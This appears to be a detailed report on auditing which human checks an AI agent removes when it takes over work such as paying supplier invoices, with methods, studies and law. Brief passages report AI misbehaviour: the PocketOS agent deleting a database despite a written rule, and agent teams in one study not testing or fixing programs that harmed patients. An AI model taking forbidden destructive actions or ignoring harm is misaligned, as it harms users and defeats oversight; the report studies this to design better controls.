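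Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that makes it harder to skip a type of unsafe control action. For every combination of controller, action and type, the model has to write an entry or explain why the type doesn't apply. They then used STPA on the tool itself and found hazards including a report that goes out with unresolved errors and a tampered description that steers the analysis. From the hazards they derived eight principles for running such a tool, alongside 21 for the analysis it writes.

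To test whether the tool could derive the principles from its own design, they ran it with different pairs of models. A strong pair, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, recovered all eight principles in the first group and 18 of the 21. A weaker pair recovered three of the eight and 12 of the 21. In a separate test on 20 adversarial prompts, instructions based on the 21 principles raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest did not raise it.

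To decide whether a model had recovered a principle, a program looked for matching phrases in the text, so an analysis could score well by using the right words. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the experiment under fixed settings. Even so, the large gap between the two pairs is a reason to run more than one model and to treat a full table as a draft.

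### Failure mode analysis and FRAM

Many organisations already use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst lists the parts of a system, asks how each could fail, and traces the effects. No part failed in the fraud scenario, so an analyst who looked only for broken parts would miss the problem. An analyst who defined failure more broadly could list "accepts a false account" as a way for the agent to fail, and would reach much the same result.

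Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, claim that in every comparison it found everything the traditional methods found, along with many more scenarios, and cost much less. For details of the comparisons, they refer readers to workshops on STPA. Sulaman, a researcher at Lund University, compared FMEA and STPA on the same system for avoiding forward collisions in cars and found that the two "deliver similar analysis results". A comparison on one system can't settle the question, but it contradicts the claim that STPA always finds more.

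The number of hazards each method finds is a weak basis for choosing between FMEA and STPA. An FMEA might have one entry for a wrong bank account where STPA has separate entries for a payment that the agent sends too early and one it should never send. The STPA list would be longer but might not cover more of what can go wrong. A company whose staff know FMEA could keep using it and borrow STPA's comparison of feedback before and after the agent was deployed.

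Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) begins with everyday work. The analyst describes what each activity needs, what it produces and what limits it, then looks at how ordinary variation in several activities can combine. In the invented company, a busy warehouse might mark a half-finished delivery as complete in the same week that a director presses for quick payment. Neither event is unusual, but together they could lead the company to pay for an unfinished delivery. FRAM suits problems of this kind, while STPA is better for finding out who had the power to stop a payment and what they knew. A FRAM analysis doesn't naturally produce a list of unsafe control actions, so it's hard to compare with the other two methods by counting results.

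### Objections to using STPA

STPA can take a lot of work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Gathering the information also takes time. For the insulin system, Rismani and colleagues met monthly with two researchers for eight months.

An inventory can be much smaller, because it has to cover only the actions that the agent took over. In the invented company, the agent took over five: holding an invoice, approving it, changing bank details, releasing a payment and removing one from a batch. By the same arithmetic, these could produce 20 unsafe control actions and 80 scenarios, which would take 20 hours at 15 minutes each. The company could begin with the actions that move money and do the others later.

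A more serious problem is that the results depend on who does the analysis. STPA provides the four types of unsafe action, but the analyst has to think of the contexts, and someone who has never worked in a payments office may not think of half-finished jobs or failing suppliers. Leveson and Thomas admit that even their detailed guide to possible causes is "almost surely incomplete", and they advise including people who know how the system works. Two analysts could also work separately and compare lists. These steps don't guarantee a complete list, but because each unsafe action refers to a hazard and each hazard to a loss, a clerk can at least see why a row is there and dispute it.

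STPA also gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that software and people don't fail at random the way worn parts do, and that people are bad at estimating how likely rare events are. They say that project teams have dismissed plausible hazards as extremely unlikely. They also cite an aircraft battery maker that calculated its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

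That is a good reason not to invent a probability for a new aircraft, but it is less convincing for a payments office, which handles enough invoices to count many of its mistakes. The company also has a limited budget for replacing checks. It can use STPA to rank the unsafe actions by the losses they lead to, but it needs its own data to find out whether false bank details turn up once a year or once a week.

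## Testing what each check caught and how many are missing from the list

The inventory lists checks that people made, but some of them may never have stopped anything. Without evidence of what each check caught, the invented company could spend a lot of money restoring a signature that never stopped a mistake, or save a little by dropping a phone call that used to stop a fraud every year. It also needs a rough idea of how many checks are missing from the inventory.

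### Refusals at about a second each

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed internal records from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off on denials for the mismatches in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

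Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so a process map would have shown a medical review here. Cigna disputes the reporting. The company told ProPublica it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* quotes a court filing in which Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory". Courthouse News reports that a federal judge in California has let part of a patients' lawsuit go ahead. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, the two sides were still questioning witnesses, and the trial date is 30 November 2027.

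If the reporting is right, an AI agent that took over those signatures would remove almost no checking. But patients still needed somebody to make the check. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". An outside doctor who read his record seven months after the test decided that it was. An organisation that finds a signature given without a check should therefore keep the condition in its inventory and record that nobody tests it, because deleting the entry would hide the missing check.

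Speed is only a rough sign of an empty check. A better measure is how often the approver disagreed with what they were asked to approve, and how often they were right. The invented company's supervisor says she used to refuse some invoices, and the payment software can count those refusals. If she refused none of the 2,400 invoices she saw in a quarter, her approval probably tested very little. Appeals would be a poor substitute for this count, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal this kind of denial.

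### Two nurses checking the same dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies of this practice and found too little evidence that it reduces errors or harm. Only three were of good quality. One found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule.

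*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), a later study of a children's hospital, suggests why the benefit is so hard to find. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these, and nurses did some form of it more than 90% of the time. But the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. The first nurse nearly always shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she had calculated. These required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

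Nurses also double-checked 416 doses when the policy left the choice to them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses than for others in the optional group. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a second check has a particular doubt, and her colleague looks for its cause. More careful nurses may also ask more often, which would produce the same result even if the second check did nothing. Counting completed double-checks would not have shown the hospital which ones were useful.

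*Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) describes a unit that stopped requiring the second check. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024) summarises the results, which covered 37,968 doses over 40 months. The unit recorded no significant change in reported drug errors, length of stay or deaths, and a single check took about two minutes, compared with nearly ten for a double check. The error count depended on staff reporting mistakes, so it would have missed any that nobody noticed.

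Patient Safety Solutions suspects that computers had already taken over the second nurse's work by calculating doses and scanning barcodes. It also describes an error that this equipment did not catch. A doctor ordered 100 units of insulin for a patient who should have had 10. The nurse scanned the drug and the patient's wristband, and the computer confirmed that both matched the order. After giving the injection, she began to think the dose was wrong for that patient, tested his blood sugar and treated him in time. No policy required her to reconsider the dose, so a study of required checks would not have measured what she did.

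In response to the review by Koyama and colleagues, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, argued that hospitals should still use independent double-checks judiciously. That is reasonable, because most of the evidence is about checks that nurses did not make independently. Koyama and colleagues also note that the studies could not measure how well double-checking prevents rare, catastrophic errors, and preventing those errors may be the best reason to double-check.

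### A second reading removed in a controlled trial

Breast screening is a much better test of what happens when an organisation removes a human check. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either double reading or a process in which an AI system determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

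*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and after finishing their own reading of a riskier examination, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas.

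*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then reported the trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
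|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with no significant rise in false alarms. If the researchers had counted only these cancers, they could not have ruled out that the extra ones were mostly slow-growing tumours that would never have done harm, while more dangerous ones were missed. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better test because they come to light whether or not a radiologist suspected them.

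Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new process only if they could rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. They could rule out a 20% rise, but they could not show that interval cancers had fallen. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the range in absolute terms, from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

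This is strong evidence that the programme could drop most of its second readings if it added this AI system. It doesn't show that those readings were useless, because the researchers removed them and added the AI at the same time. The researchers also didn't test AI reading alone, since a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The software failed for 342 women in the AI group, who received standard reading instead, and the researchers still counted them in the AI group. An organisation testing an agent should likewise include the cases where the agent fails in its results, because breakdowns are part of how the new process works.

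A payments office can measure a similar outcome even if it can't run a trial this large. Its nearest equivalent to an interval cancer is a wrong payment that is discovered later, for example when a supplier's statement doesn't match the company's accounts. Those are the mistakes to count before and after removing a check.

### Running the agent without letting it act

During a shadow run, people keep deciding the real cases, so the organisation gets some evidence before it removes anyone. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to using agents in small and medium-sized companies, calls this "the most important discipline" in its 90-day plan for a first agent. It says a shadow run should reveal missing data, needless escalations and "hidden employee correction work", such as a clerk fixing the same supplier's invoices every month.

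People and the agent have to decide separately. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in which the hospital hid the AI system's output from radiologists and later compared it with their work. If clerks can see the agent's answer, they may go along with it, as the second nurse did when the first had already told her the dose. The agent mustn't see the clerks' decisions either, because an agent that reads a "hold" status in the payment system can agree with the clerk without checking anything.

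New cases can also differ enough from old ones that a system's settings need to change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 old mammograms, in which the system found more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence anyone's care. The new cases differed enough that the researchers had to adjust the score at which the system flags a mammogram, which the earlier test alone would not have shown.

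The invented company skipped this step, but it could still pay former clerks to decide every invoice for four weeks while the agent only records its choices. At their old rate, the clerks would hold about 110 of roughly 3,700 invoices, including perhaps 34 with unchanged bank details. This might be enough to show that the agent misses those with unchanged bank details, but it would show little about which of the clerks' reasons mattered.

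A shadow run also stops at the agent's first different choice. If the agent would have emailed the supplier, nobody knows what the supplier would have replied or what the agent would have done next. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals introduce AI, found that such trials are useful but that hospitals run them in different ways and have no formal guidance. Before it starts, an organisation should therefore write down which disagreements would count against the agent.

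### Replaying the held invoices

Replay is quicker because it uses old cases whose outcome is already known. The invented company takes the 360 invoices that clerks held in the last quarter before it deployed the agent and works out what would have happened if it had paid them. Suppliers' replies, credit notes and warehouse records show that 54 of the holds prevented a wrong payment and that the other 306 invoices were fine.

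The company then gives the agent each invoice as it stood on the day it arrived, without the clerk's hold, notes or later emails.

| Bank details | Clerks held | Real problems | Agent stops | Agent lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recently changed | 248 | 36 | 35 | 1 |
| Not changed | 112 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| All held invoices | 360 | 54 | 40 | 14 |

The agent stops 74% of the real problems overall, including 97% of those with changed bank details but only 28% of the others. The 28% is based on only 18 invoices, so the true rate could be from about 10% to 53%, but even 53% would leave a serious gap.

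The table also shows that clerks were right about 16% of the 112 unexplained holds, compared with 15% of the holds on changed bank details. Their unexplained suspicions, which the agent mostly lacks, were about as reliable as the ones a simple rule could describe.

The result for changed bank details is more encouraging. The agent places fewer of these holds than the clerks did but still stops 35 of the 36 real problems, so most of the holds it no longer places were probably unnecessary. The company also has to count how many of the 306 harmless invoices the agent holds in the replay, because an agent that held every invoice would stop all 54 problems and be useless.

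To find out why the agent let 13 invoices through, the company can replay them with more information. It might add the supplier's covering email, then earlier invoices, then the warehouse's answer about unfinished work. If the agent stops an invoice once it has the email, it had lacked information it needed. If it still pays, the cause may be its instructions or its ability to recognise the problem. Each invoice needs several runs because a language-model agent can decide the same case differently on different days.

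As with the decision tree, the company should set some cases aside from the start, because staff could rewrite the agent's instructions until they fit only these 18 invoices. *READY or Not* (2026), which tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases, sets cases aside in this way to confirm that an agent and the people overseeing it are reliable enough together. It argues that an agent's success rate alone cannot show whether it is ready to deploy. The invented company should therefore also find out which of the 14 invoices somebody else would still have stopped. For example, the supervisor might have stopped any above €50,000.

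### What the clerks also missed

The replay includes only the 54 problems that clerks caught, so the agent can match the clerks' score but not beat it. Suppose clerks had also paid 30 bad invoices that quarter without noticing, and the agent would have stopped 20 of those. With the 40 it stopped in the replay, the agent would have stopped 60 of 84 bad invoices, against the clerks' 54. The company would be better off overall with the agent, although it would still have lost the checks that caught the 14 problems the agent missed in the replay.

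The same bias can make a new system look better than it is. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares an older and a newer version of an AI model on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so the newer version did no better. A test using only the cancers that radiologists had caught would have wrongly made the newer version look better at finding the ones they missed.

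Those researchers could make the comparison because interval cancers eventually come to light. Wrong payments often don't, so the company has to look for them by auditing a random sample of invoices that nobody stopped. The auditor phones the supplier on a number from the contract, asks the warehouse what arrived and compares the goods with earlier bills. This is more than a clerk would have done on the day, but just rereading the file would mostly repeat the original decision, including its mistakes.

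The company needs a random sample to estimate how many bad invoices get through. Auditing suspicious-looking invoices will find more bad ones, but it will miss those that look normal, and the company can't calculate an overall rate from the results. It can do both kinds of audit as long as it keeps the results separate.

Random audits take a lot of work and find few errors. If the clerks paid 30 bad invoices out of 11,640 in the quarter, an audit of 400 would find about one, with a 35% chance of finding none. The company could audit 100 invoices every month and add up the results, which would also show whether the rate of bad payments rises after somebody changes the agent.

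### Checks that matter once in 10,000 cases

Some of the most valuable checks almost never catch anything. As with the sample of closed invoices, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a check that catches one case in 10,000 and a pilot of 500 cases, this gives:

0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

There is a 95% chance that the pilot will include no cases that needed the check, in which case the agent will look equally safe whether or not it performs the check.

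The company can turn the formula round to find how many cases it needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

For one case in 10,000, the answer is about 30,000. The invented company handles that many invoices in seven and a half months.

Seeing the agent stop one such case still wouldn't prove much, because an agent that stops only half of them has an even chance of stopping that one. To be 95% confident that the agent stops at least nine in ten, the company would have to see it stop 29 out of 29. If one invoice in 10,000 has this kind of problem, the company would need about 290,000 invoices to see 29 cases, which would take six years. The Swedish researchers faced a milder version of this difficulty. Interval cancers affect fewer than two women in 1,000, and the researchers calculated that they needed 100,000 participants to rule out a 20% rise.

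Planting errors is faster than waiting for real ones. Someone takes 29 genuine invoices and makes one change to each, such as replacing the account number or adding a charge for fitting shelves that nobody has fitted. The agent processes the altered invoices and the originals in a copy of the payment system that can't send money. The originals are included because an agent that withholds payment on both versions of an invoice hasn't detected the change.

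Researchers have long tested people by planting errors. In a simulation that Koyama and colleagues describe, 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient with a wrong drug and a wrong dose planted among the medications. Among the pairs who double-checked, all caught the wrong drug but only 33% caught the wrong dose. Among those who used a single check, 54% caught the wrong drug and 9% caught the wrong dose. The two groups used different drugs, which may explain some of the difference.

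The rates also vary a lot between types of error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, 63% of participants noticed that a drug had expired and 55% noticed a documented allergy, while 95% drew up the correct volume. The invented company should therefore plant enough errors to test each check separately. If it planted 50 changed bank accounts and two unfinished jobs, it would learn almost nothing about unfinished jobs from a high overall score.

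Giving the same planted errors to a few former clerks would be useful. If the clerks also miss most of the errors, the agent's failures on those invoices don't show that the company has lost a check. The clerks shouldn't know how many errors there are, since people look harder when they expect to find something.

Planted errors can measure how often the agent makes a check that is already in the inventory, though the person who plants them may leave clues that a real fraudster wouldn't. They can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs in real invoices, and because they only test problems that somebody has thought of, they can't reveal a check that nobody has listed.

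### Estimating how many decision points are missing

An organisation can try using capture-recapture to estimate how many decision points are missing from its list. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch some more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish. Software engineers use the same method to estimate how many defects remain in a document or program after several people have inspected it.

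Suppose the invented company has two teams go through the old payment workflow without talking to each other. The first lists 14 decision points and the second lists 18, with nine on both lists. Together they have found 23 different decision points (14 + 18 − 9).

The second team found nine of the first team's 14, or 64%. If it found the same share of all the decision points, its 18 are 64% of the total. Written as a formula, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the lengths of the two lists and *m* for the number in common, the estimate is:

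*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 14 × 18 ÷ 9 = 28

The teams know of 23 checks, so about five are missing. This estimate is very uncertain because the lists are so short. A standard calculation puts the total between 23, which would mean that none are missing, and about 34.

The estimate also depends on deciding which entries match. One team might write "query an odd amount" and the other "compare the price with last time", and somebody has to judge whether these are the same decision point. If seven entries match instead of nine, the estimate rises from 28 to 36. The teams should agree on how broad an entry should be before they start, and someone from neither team should do the matching.

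A more serious problem is that some decision points are much easier to find than others. Suppose the workflow has 50 decision points: ten obvious ones, such as approving an invoice, and 40 obscure ones. Each team finds nine of the obvious ones, with eight in common. The first team also finds five obscure ones and the second finds nine, with one in common. The lists again contain 14 and 18 entries with nine in common, so the estimate is still 28, but 27 decision points are missing from both lists instead of five. This error is likely in practice because implicit judgements are mostly obscure. When both teams worked in the same way, the company should treat the estimate as closer to a minimum.

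The estimate can instead be too high if one team uses system logs and the other interviews people. The logs will show holds and overrides, and the interviews will bring up phone calls and remembered suppliers, so the lists will have little in common even if both teams did well. With only four entries in common, the estimate would be 14 × 18 ÷ 4 = 63, although the teams might already have found nearly everything. A decision point that left no record and that nobody remembers would be missing from both lists, and the formula couldn't correct for it.

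To reduce both errors, each team can use logs and interviews, but with different invoices and different former staff. More teams would also help. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors, which is more than most payments offices could spare. With several lists, an analyst can use models that allow for some items being harder to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), which applies such models to software bugs, gives an example in which six samples of bug reports contain 12 different bugs. Seven of the 12 appear in only one sample, and the model predicts 24 bugs in total.

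With two teams, the company can still learn from the entries that only one team found. Five were only on the first list, and nine were only on the second. If most of those 14 came from a single talkative clerk or one unusual month of invoices, the company should next interview a different clerk about a different month.

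## Deciding what replaces each check and keeping the inventory current

In the replay of old invoices, the invented company's agent let through 14 bad invoices that clerks had stopped. The company sorts them by cause. Six billed for unfinished work, and four charged again for goods the company had already paid for. Two were requests for advance payment by suppliers that were about to fail. One followed an email that falsely claimed to be from a director, and one listed a fraudster's bank account. Rehiring every clerk would probably stop most of these, but some have cheaper remedies.

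### Six ways to replace a check

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or restore a human decision | A mistake would be serious or permanent, or the check needs knowledge that nobody can write down | It is slow, and the person may approve without looking |
| Review a sample | Mistakes are small and the company can correct them later | Most individual mistakes still get through |
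| Write a fixed rule | Somebody can state the condition exactly, and the data exists | It misses whatever its author didn't foresee |
| Give the agent the missing information | In testing, the agent stopped the bad cases once it had that information | A fraudster may be able to alter the new information too |
| Add a second automated check | The second check can use a different source from the agent | Both systems may miss the same thing |
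| Accept the loss, with a named owner | Replacing the check would cost more than it saves | People forget that anyone made this choice |

A fixed rule belongs in the payment software, not just in the agent's instructions. PocketOS had given its agent a written rule against destructive commands, but the agent deleted the database anyway. If the payment software blocks a second payment for the same delivery, the agent can't make an exception.

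Giving the agent more information can backfire. The clerks spotted false requests from directors by reading the covering emails. Sending those emails to the agent might help it do the same, but it could also let an urgent email push the agent into approving a false request, which can't happen while it doesn't see them. To find out which effect is stronger, the company would have to replay the old invoices with the emails attached, add some planted fakes, and check whether the agent flags more of the false requests or approves more of them.

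Reviewing a random sample can eventually show that mistakes have become much more common, but it doesn't replace a check that stopped each one. Suppose four of the 2,280 invoices between €5,000 and €50,000 in a quarter are for things the department didn't need. A reviewer who looks at 50 of these invoices a month, chosen at random, sees 150 a quarter, or under 7%. At that rate, the reviewer would come across about one of the 16 bad invoices in a year.

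### Weighing severity, frequency and cost

Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, suggests multiplying scope by severity to quickly judge what an agent could damage. An agent that can reach one file is less of a worry than one that can reach the whole organisation's files. A payments office would ask how much money could leave before anyone noticed, as well as how large a single bad payment could be. The guide recommends granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task.

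Where mistakes are fairly frequent and no single one is disastrous, the company can estimate what it loses by leaving a check out:

loss per quarter = bad cases × share that nobody else stops × average loss after recovery

The replay found six cases of unfinished work, and nobody else would have stopped them. Suppose the suppliers would have finished four of the jobs anyway and the company would have lost €6,000 on each of the other two. The average loss is €2,000 per case, so the total is 6 × 1 × €2,000 = €12,000 a quarter. If the company receives 300 invoices a quarter for this kind of work, and an employee paid €40 an hour takes five minutes to confirm each one, the check costs €1,000 a quarter and is clearly worth restoring.

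For failing suppliers, by contrast, the estimated cost of the check is higher than the loss. The two advance payments would have cost €3,100 in total, while watching every supplier for signs of trouble might take 100 hours a quarter, or €4,000. Accepting the loss is reasonable, although an estimate from two cases is very rough. If four suppliers failed in the next quarter, the check would be worth its cost. Whoever accepts a loss should therefore write down the amount at which they will reconsider.

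This arithmetic works badly for rare disasters, because a single payment can cost more than years of small mistakes. In those cases, whether a mistake can be reversed should count for more than the average cost. The agent stopped 35 of the 36 bad invoices with changed bank details, but with so few cases its true miss rate could be as high as about 15%, or five invoices a quarter. A fraudster can empty an account long before the supplier complains. A phone call before each payment to a new account would take at most 40 hours a quarter, based on 400 invoices at six minutes a call.

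The choice of replacement also depends on whether anyone can write the check as a complete rule, such as "The quantity billed must not exceed the quantity delivered." An organisation that forces a judgement like "This doesn't sound like our director" into a rule will probably end up with a list of suspicious phrases that fraudsters can avoid.

### When the law requires a person

Legal duties take priority over these calculations. In January 2017, Michigan's governor signed an act requiring human verification of unemployment fraud findings, which could carry penalties of up to four times the overpayment (Associated Press, 2017). The act took effect that April and forbids the state's unemployment agency to base a fraud finding solely on a discrepancy that a computer has identified (Michigan Legislature, 2016). A person must "examine the facts and independently determine" that the violation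 was wilful or intentional.

The same act also covers the information this person needs. For benefit years starting on or after 1 May 2017, the agency must have weekly wage figures from the employer before it can establish fraud based on unreported earnings. The law therefore requires a human reviewer, a question about intent and the data that had been missing, which makes it much more useful than a requirement for human review alone. Michigan needed all three because involving staff had not been enough to prevent wrong findings. The version of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* that took effect in July 2026 still requires a person to examine the facts.

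The act lets an "employee or agent" of the agency do the examining. In 2016 "agent" presumably meant a person acting on the agency's behalf, so it would be unsafe to assume the word covers an AI agent.

The Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency's *Unemp. Benefit Reduction; Penalties* (2016) warned that the administrative cost of restoring the check could be "significant and ongoing", and that human decisions and shorter deadlines could lead to significantly fewer fraud actions and less penalty revenue. But the state's unemployment agency later reversed most of the computer-only findings, so much of that revenue was money it should never have demanded. An organisation deciding whether to restore a check should not count the loss of such revenue as a cost.

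In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

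A signature doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement must be meaningful, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that even a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so an organisation should check the current text. Most supplier invoices fall outside the article because it protects individuals, not companies.

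The EU's AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them while they operate, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people who oversee these systems must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Requiring separate verification matters because the second nurse in the hospital study rarely worked independently.

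These high-risk rules do not apply yet. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include deciding whether to grant or reclaim public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

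An agent that pays suppliers is not on the Annex III list. If an organisation's agent is covered, using a compliant product may not be enough to make its oversight compliant. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The organisation controls much of that context, including how many cases a reviewer must handle per hour.

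### How well people review an agent that is usually right

Reviewing is harder when mistakes are rare. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders are starting to worry about "glazed-eyed workers" who miss errors made by models that are usually right.

On the earlier assumptions, the invented company's agent would pay about 24 bad invoices a quarter, or one in every 500 it pays. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each invoice would read for about 16 hours between bad ones. The vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited found that useful attention lasts about half an hour at most. Reviewing every invoice would take nearly 400 hours a quarter, and the company still wouldn't know how many bad ones the reviewer had missed.

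The same person would be more useful checking invoices with changed bank details. Clerks found 36 real problems among 400 such invoices, so a reviewer who phoned the supplier each time would find a problem about once in every 11 calls, which gives them a reason to stay alert and regular practice. The reviewer needs to check all 400, not only those the agent queried, to see what the agent missed.

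People can work well with software that is usually right, as the radiologists in the Swedish screening trial did. They finished their own reading before turning on the computer's marks, which probably helped them keep their own judgement, though the trial didn't test the effect of this order separately. A payments office can do the same by having the reviewer decide before seeing the agent's answer.

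The company should also test its reviewers, for example by planting a few altered invoices each month, as in its tests of the agent, and counting how many the reviewer stops. In the simulation with nurses, even pairs who double-checked caught only 33% of the planted wrong doses. If the payments reviewer does no better, the company should rate the check in the inventory as weaker than "a person reviews this" implies.

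### Giving the check to another agent

A second agent can check the first one's work without getting bored. LaunchDarkly, a software company, describes a validator agent that compares another agent's diagnosis and repair plan with the original alert. The validator can approve the plan, rewrite it, or reject it and pass the case to a person. The company says the validator "does not rubber-stamp anything", and a team could test that claim by planting errors for it to catch.

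*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. It compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient, but nobody could do both. The researchers then measured how many of the sepsis cases each finished program caught.

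In the basic team, a manager split the job among eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than a single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data or notice that it would harm patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it, often because the fault was outside their own part. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

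Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any file, raised the share of cases caught across the models by about 26 percentage points. Having the manager also write a safety specification brought the gain to about 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable.

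The result was less clear for a program that recommended news articles, where the same behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one model. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Anthropic's models, and another model labelled the behaviour in the transcripts. The safety lead helped the team catch more sepsis cases, but the team also spent more to do so.

Still, the study is good evidence that we shouldn't assume agents in a chain will check each other's work. If the invented company splits its agent into one that matches, one that approves and one that pays, it should make one of them responsible for deciding whether the payment should be made at all, and let that agent stop it. A named person should be accountable for that agent's results.

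A separate source of information may matter more than a second opinion, as with the treasury officer's phone call. Two agents reading the same altered invoice would both accept a false account number, but a program that compares the number with the bank's records could catch it.

### What one Amazon team leaves to its engineers

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an unusually specific division of work between an agent and an on-call engineer. Somarouthu's team runs the service behind Kiro, the Amazon tool that the Financial Times linked to the Cost Explorer outage. The team uses Kiro to investigate its own alarms. When an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis, the explanations it had ruled out and a recommended next step within 14 minutes. The engineer only had to decide whether to escalate the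 problem or fix a bug.

The agent can search logs and inspect Amazon accounts with read-only credentials, and it can post its findings. Only people may resolve a ticket or change its severity. The agent also drafts some repairs, which an engineer must review. Each claim it posts links to the query that produced it, so an engineer can check the evidence instead of judging whether the summary sounds right. In ambiguous cases, the team asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree.

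This is the vendor's own account, so it is good evidence of the limits the team chose but weak evidence of how often the diagnoses are correct. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, which supports restricting the rest. The remaining 3.1% could still account for more than 3.1% of the risk, since PocketOS lost its database to one command.

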